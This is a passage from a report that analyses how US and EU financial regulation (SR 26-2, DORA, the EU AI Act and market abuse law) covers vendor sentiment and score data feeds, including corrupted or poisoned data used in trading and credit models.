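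The law firm Kramer Levin noted at the time that the SEC had not charged any of App Annie's trading customers. Patterson Belknap warned that a fund that knowingly bought data the vendor had no right to share would risk a fraud case. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law thought the SEC could also pursue funds that had not properly checked where their data came from. These legal risks concern inside information, so a fund can meet its duty to check a feed's origin and still train its models on inaccurate scores.

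### US guidance on bank models

Banks get more detailed advice on vendor data than funds do. On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, issued new guidance on the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, in place since 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats data as a vendor product, along with ready-made parameters and complete models. The regulators acknowledge that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but they still expect the principles to apply. They recommend that a bank or an outside examiner validate vendor products. The bank should understand a vendor model's design, the data used to develop it and its performance, and then keep comparing its output with actual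 outcomes. When a bank builds its own model, testing can include assessing the quality and relevance of the input data. The regulators also ask banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data, such as when one vendor's scores feed them all.

SR 11-7 was stricter than SR 26-2. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 11-7 called for banks to obtain evidence from vendors of how their models were developed, validate the models independently and plan for a vendor's failure. SR 26-2 does not explicitly mention such plans, so a bank that depends on one feed has less regulatory pressure to train a fallback model.

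The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It does not cover hedge funds. It is not binding, and the regulators have said they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or run its business unsafely.

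### Does a language model's score fall outside?

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly, but it does not define either term. It covers other AI models, so FinBERT, which only classifies text, should fall within the guidance.

The exclusion for generative models probably covers a score from a chat model, because it refers to types of model and makes no exception for particular uses. Glasserman and Lin used GPT-3.5 much like a classifier, asking only for YES, NO or UNKNOWN. One could argue that this use is not generative, but GPT-3.5 is still a generative model when its answers are short.

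The guidance may still cover the score as data. If a bank feeds the score into an ordinary regression, the regression is a covered model and the score is one of its inputs. The bank should assess the score's quality and compare the regression's forecasts with later results, but SR 26-2 does not call for validating the language model that produced the score.

This gap matters for historical scores because the surest way to recognise the risk of hindsight is to ask when the language model's training data ended. SR 26-2 recommends that kind of question for conventional vendor models but not for generative ones. A vendor could also take its scoring model outside the guidance by replacing FinBERT with a chat model, and the column in the bank's table would look the same.

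The regulators expect banks to use their general risk controls for anything SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Data feeds under the EU's resilience act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), unlike SR 26-2, is binding. Since January 2025 it has set rules for how banks, insurers, investment firms and most fund managers handle technology risks, including risks from suppliers. Many of these rules apply only if the supplier provides an information and communication technology (ICT) service.

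The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. A daily sentiment feed seems to fit it, but a one-time purchase of an archive may not, because the service isn't ongoing.

The European Commission supports a broad reading. Its answer, published as EIOPA's *DORA030*, makes each financial firm responsible for deciding which of its services qualify. As an exception, if a regulated financial company provides a data service as part of a regulated financial service, the whole counts as a financial service. Stock exchanges had argued for this kind of treatment through their federation, FESE (2024), which considered market data part of their regulated business even though computers deliver it. A sentiment vendor that is not a regulated financial company can't use the exception.

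Some cases remain unclear. ESMA, the EU markets authority, was asked whether credit bureaus' data count as an ICT service, but it rejected the question without answering it (*The activities of credit bureaus (credit reporting agencies)*, 2024). It also rejected a question about whether a service must be both digital and a data service to qualify (*Definition on ICT services*, 2025).

DORA requires every firm to keep a register of its ICT contracts, in the format set by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). The regulation's list of ICT service types includes subscriptions to data providers, which suggests that supplying data alone is enough to count as an ICT service.

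If a feed is an ICT service, Article 30 of DORA prescribes part of the contract. The requirements are stricter if the feed supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law:

| Contracts | Required terms | What they could mean for a score feed |
|---|---|---|
| All ICT services | Protection of the data's availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality | Controls against tampering with files |
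| All ICT services | Help from the vendor after an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance | Help in finding which scores an intruder changed |
| All ICT services | Service levels, termination rights and cooperation with regulators | A way to leave a vendor that repeatedly sends faulty files |
| Critical or important functions | Precise performance targets and notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Warning of some changes to sources or scoring models |
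| Critical or important functions | Rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its regulator | An examination of how the vendor produces and edits scores |
| Critical or important functions | Tested contingency plans and an adequate transition period on exit | Time to switch to another vendor or a fallback model |

None of these terms explicitly requires the scores to be correct or the history to stay unchanged. A firm could argue that a vendor breaches the integrity clause by secretly rewriting its archive, but the vendor might reply that the clause protects against tampering, not authorised corrections.

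A bank can't avoid supervision by classifying a data feed as a non-ICT service. On 18 September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on managing the risks of non-ICT services from third parties, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The guidelines focus on services that support critical or important functions.

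### Large data vendors under direct oversight

DORA also lets the three European financial authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 "critical" providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes their services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The list, which PwC Legal reproduces, includes Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk Limited but not RavenPack. The LSEG group sells the MarketPsych sentiment feed and the ESG scores formerly branded Refinitiv.

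The authorities can request information from these companies, inspect them and issue recommendations, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They check whether a company manages technology risk well enough to keep its services resilient. These checks might uncover weak protection against intruders, but they don't assess whether an ESG score is fair or whether an archive is free of hindsight. Financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

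Some sentiment vendors rely on language models, whose developers are not yet on the list. At a conference in Paris in early December 2026, officials suggested that specialised AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

The UK has a similar scheme. The government added five companies to it on 17 November 2026, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only specific services that could disrupt many financial firms at once.

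### The EU AI Act and credit models

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions data poisoning by name. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Two of its articles are especially relevant to features bought from vendors.

Article 10, on data governance, requires a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, to have suitable procedures for choosing, collecting and preparing training data, and to record where the data came from. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A provider that bought a column of unexplained scores and never checked them would struggle to show that it had complied.

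Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, a provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The article also covers manipulated inputs ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion") and tampering with pre-trained components. It mainly addresses attacks by "unauthorised third parties", a term that clearly includes an intruder who alters a vendor's files but may not include a vendor that alters its own archive. Article 10 fills part of this gap because it concerns data quality, regardless of who caused the errors.

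These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules.

Annex III lists two financial uses:

- judging the creditworthiness of individuals or giving them a credit score, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud
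- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

A bank that trains its own model for consumer loans is the provider under the EU AI Act and is responsible for the features it buys. The feature vendor has no direct duty under Article 10, but Article 25 requires a written agreement in which suppliers of tools, services and components promise the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. If a vendor instead sells a finished AI credit score for individuals, the system that produces the score is high-risk, and the vendor may be its provider.

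The high-risk list does not include models that score only businesses, like those WeBank builds with an invoice agency. It does not include trading models either, so a fund that trains one on sentiment scores has no duties under Articles 10 and 15. Both are left out because the high-risk category is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. However, MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls and to prevent erroneous orders, including those caused by false data.

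### When false data become market manipulation

The rules above mostly concern how companies manage their data. A person who plants false data may also be guilty of market manipulation, which US and EU law define differently.

In the US, the SEC usually relies on Rule 10b-5, as it did against App Annie. To win a civil case, it must show four things:

1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement, or used some other deceptive scheme.
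2. The deception was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.
3. It was connected with the purchase or sale of securities.
4. The defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that carelessness is not enough.

The SEC must show that each point is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and show that the defendant acted wilfully. Investors who sue for damages must also prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss.

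Mark Jakob's hoax about Emulex easily met these conditions. A single false sentiment tag would be harder to prosecute, because RavenPack's wrong scores moved prices so little that a defendant could argue one tag was not material. Prosecutors would have a better case against an employee who falsified hundreds of tags for a bribe.

Commodities law has a more specific offence of knowingly delivering false reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price. In the early 2000s, the US futures regulator fined several energy companies whose traders had reported false natural-gas trades to publishers of price indexes. These traders corrupted a data product at its source, as a malicious feature supplier would.

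In the EU, the Market Abuse Regulation prohibits spreading information that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's price, supply or demand. The regulator must show that the person knew or should have known that the information was false. This is a lower standard than in the US because carelessness can be enough. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the person traded or profited. Separate clauses cover false inputs to benchmarks, such as interest-rate indexes, and any deceptive behaviour likely to affect a price. Attempts are also illegal. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional cases, but not others.

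Applying these rules to the types of corruption described earlier gives different results:

| Conduct | US securities law | EU market abuse law |
|---|---|---|
| A trader plants a false story and bets on the price move | Fraud, if the story is material | Manipulation |
| A vendor's employee falsifies live scores and trades before subscribers do | Probably fraud, as a deceptive scheme | Probably manipulation, if the scores are likely to affect the price |
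| A hacker posts a false news report as a prank | Uncertain, because the link to securities trading may be missing | Probably manipulation, even without a profit |
| A rival corrupts one fund's stored history so that it loses money | Uncertain, since the deception may reach only a computer model | Only if the fund's trades are likely to affect prices or send false signals |
| A vendor secretly improves its archive to win customers | Possibly fraud, on the App Annie theory | Probably not manipulation, because the edits do not target market prices |
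| A vendor's software makes an honest mistake | Not fraud | Normally not manipulation, but carelessness leaves some risk |

The fourth case is the closest to classic data poisoning, but market manipulation law fits it poorly. If an intruder broke into the fund's systems, the law on unauthorised access to computers fits better, because prosecutors would not have to show any effect on the market. That law may not apply if the false values came from the vendor, which had permission to deliver files. The fund would then have to rely on general fraud law or its contract with the vendor.

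Intent is often the hardest point to prove, but regulators can obtain evidence outside the data that a buyer can't get. In the App Annie case, the chief data scientist refused to take part and told Schmitt directly that altering the estimates after the model had run was inappropriate, which was useful evidence of intent.
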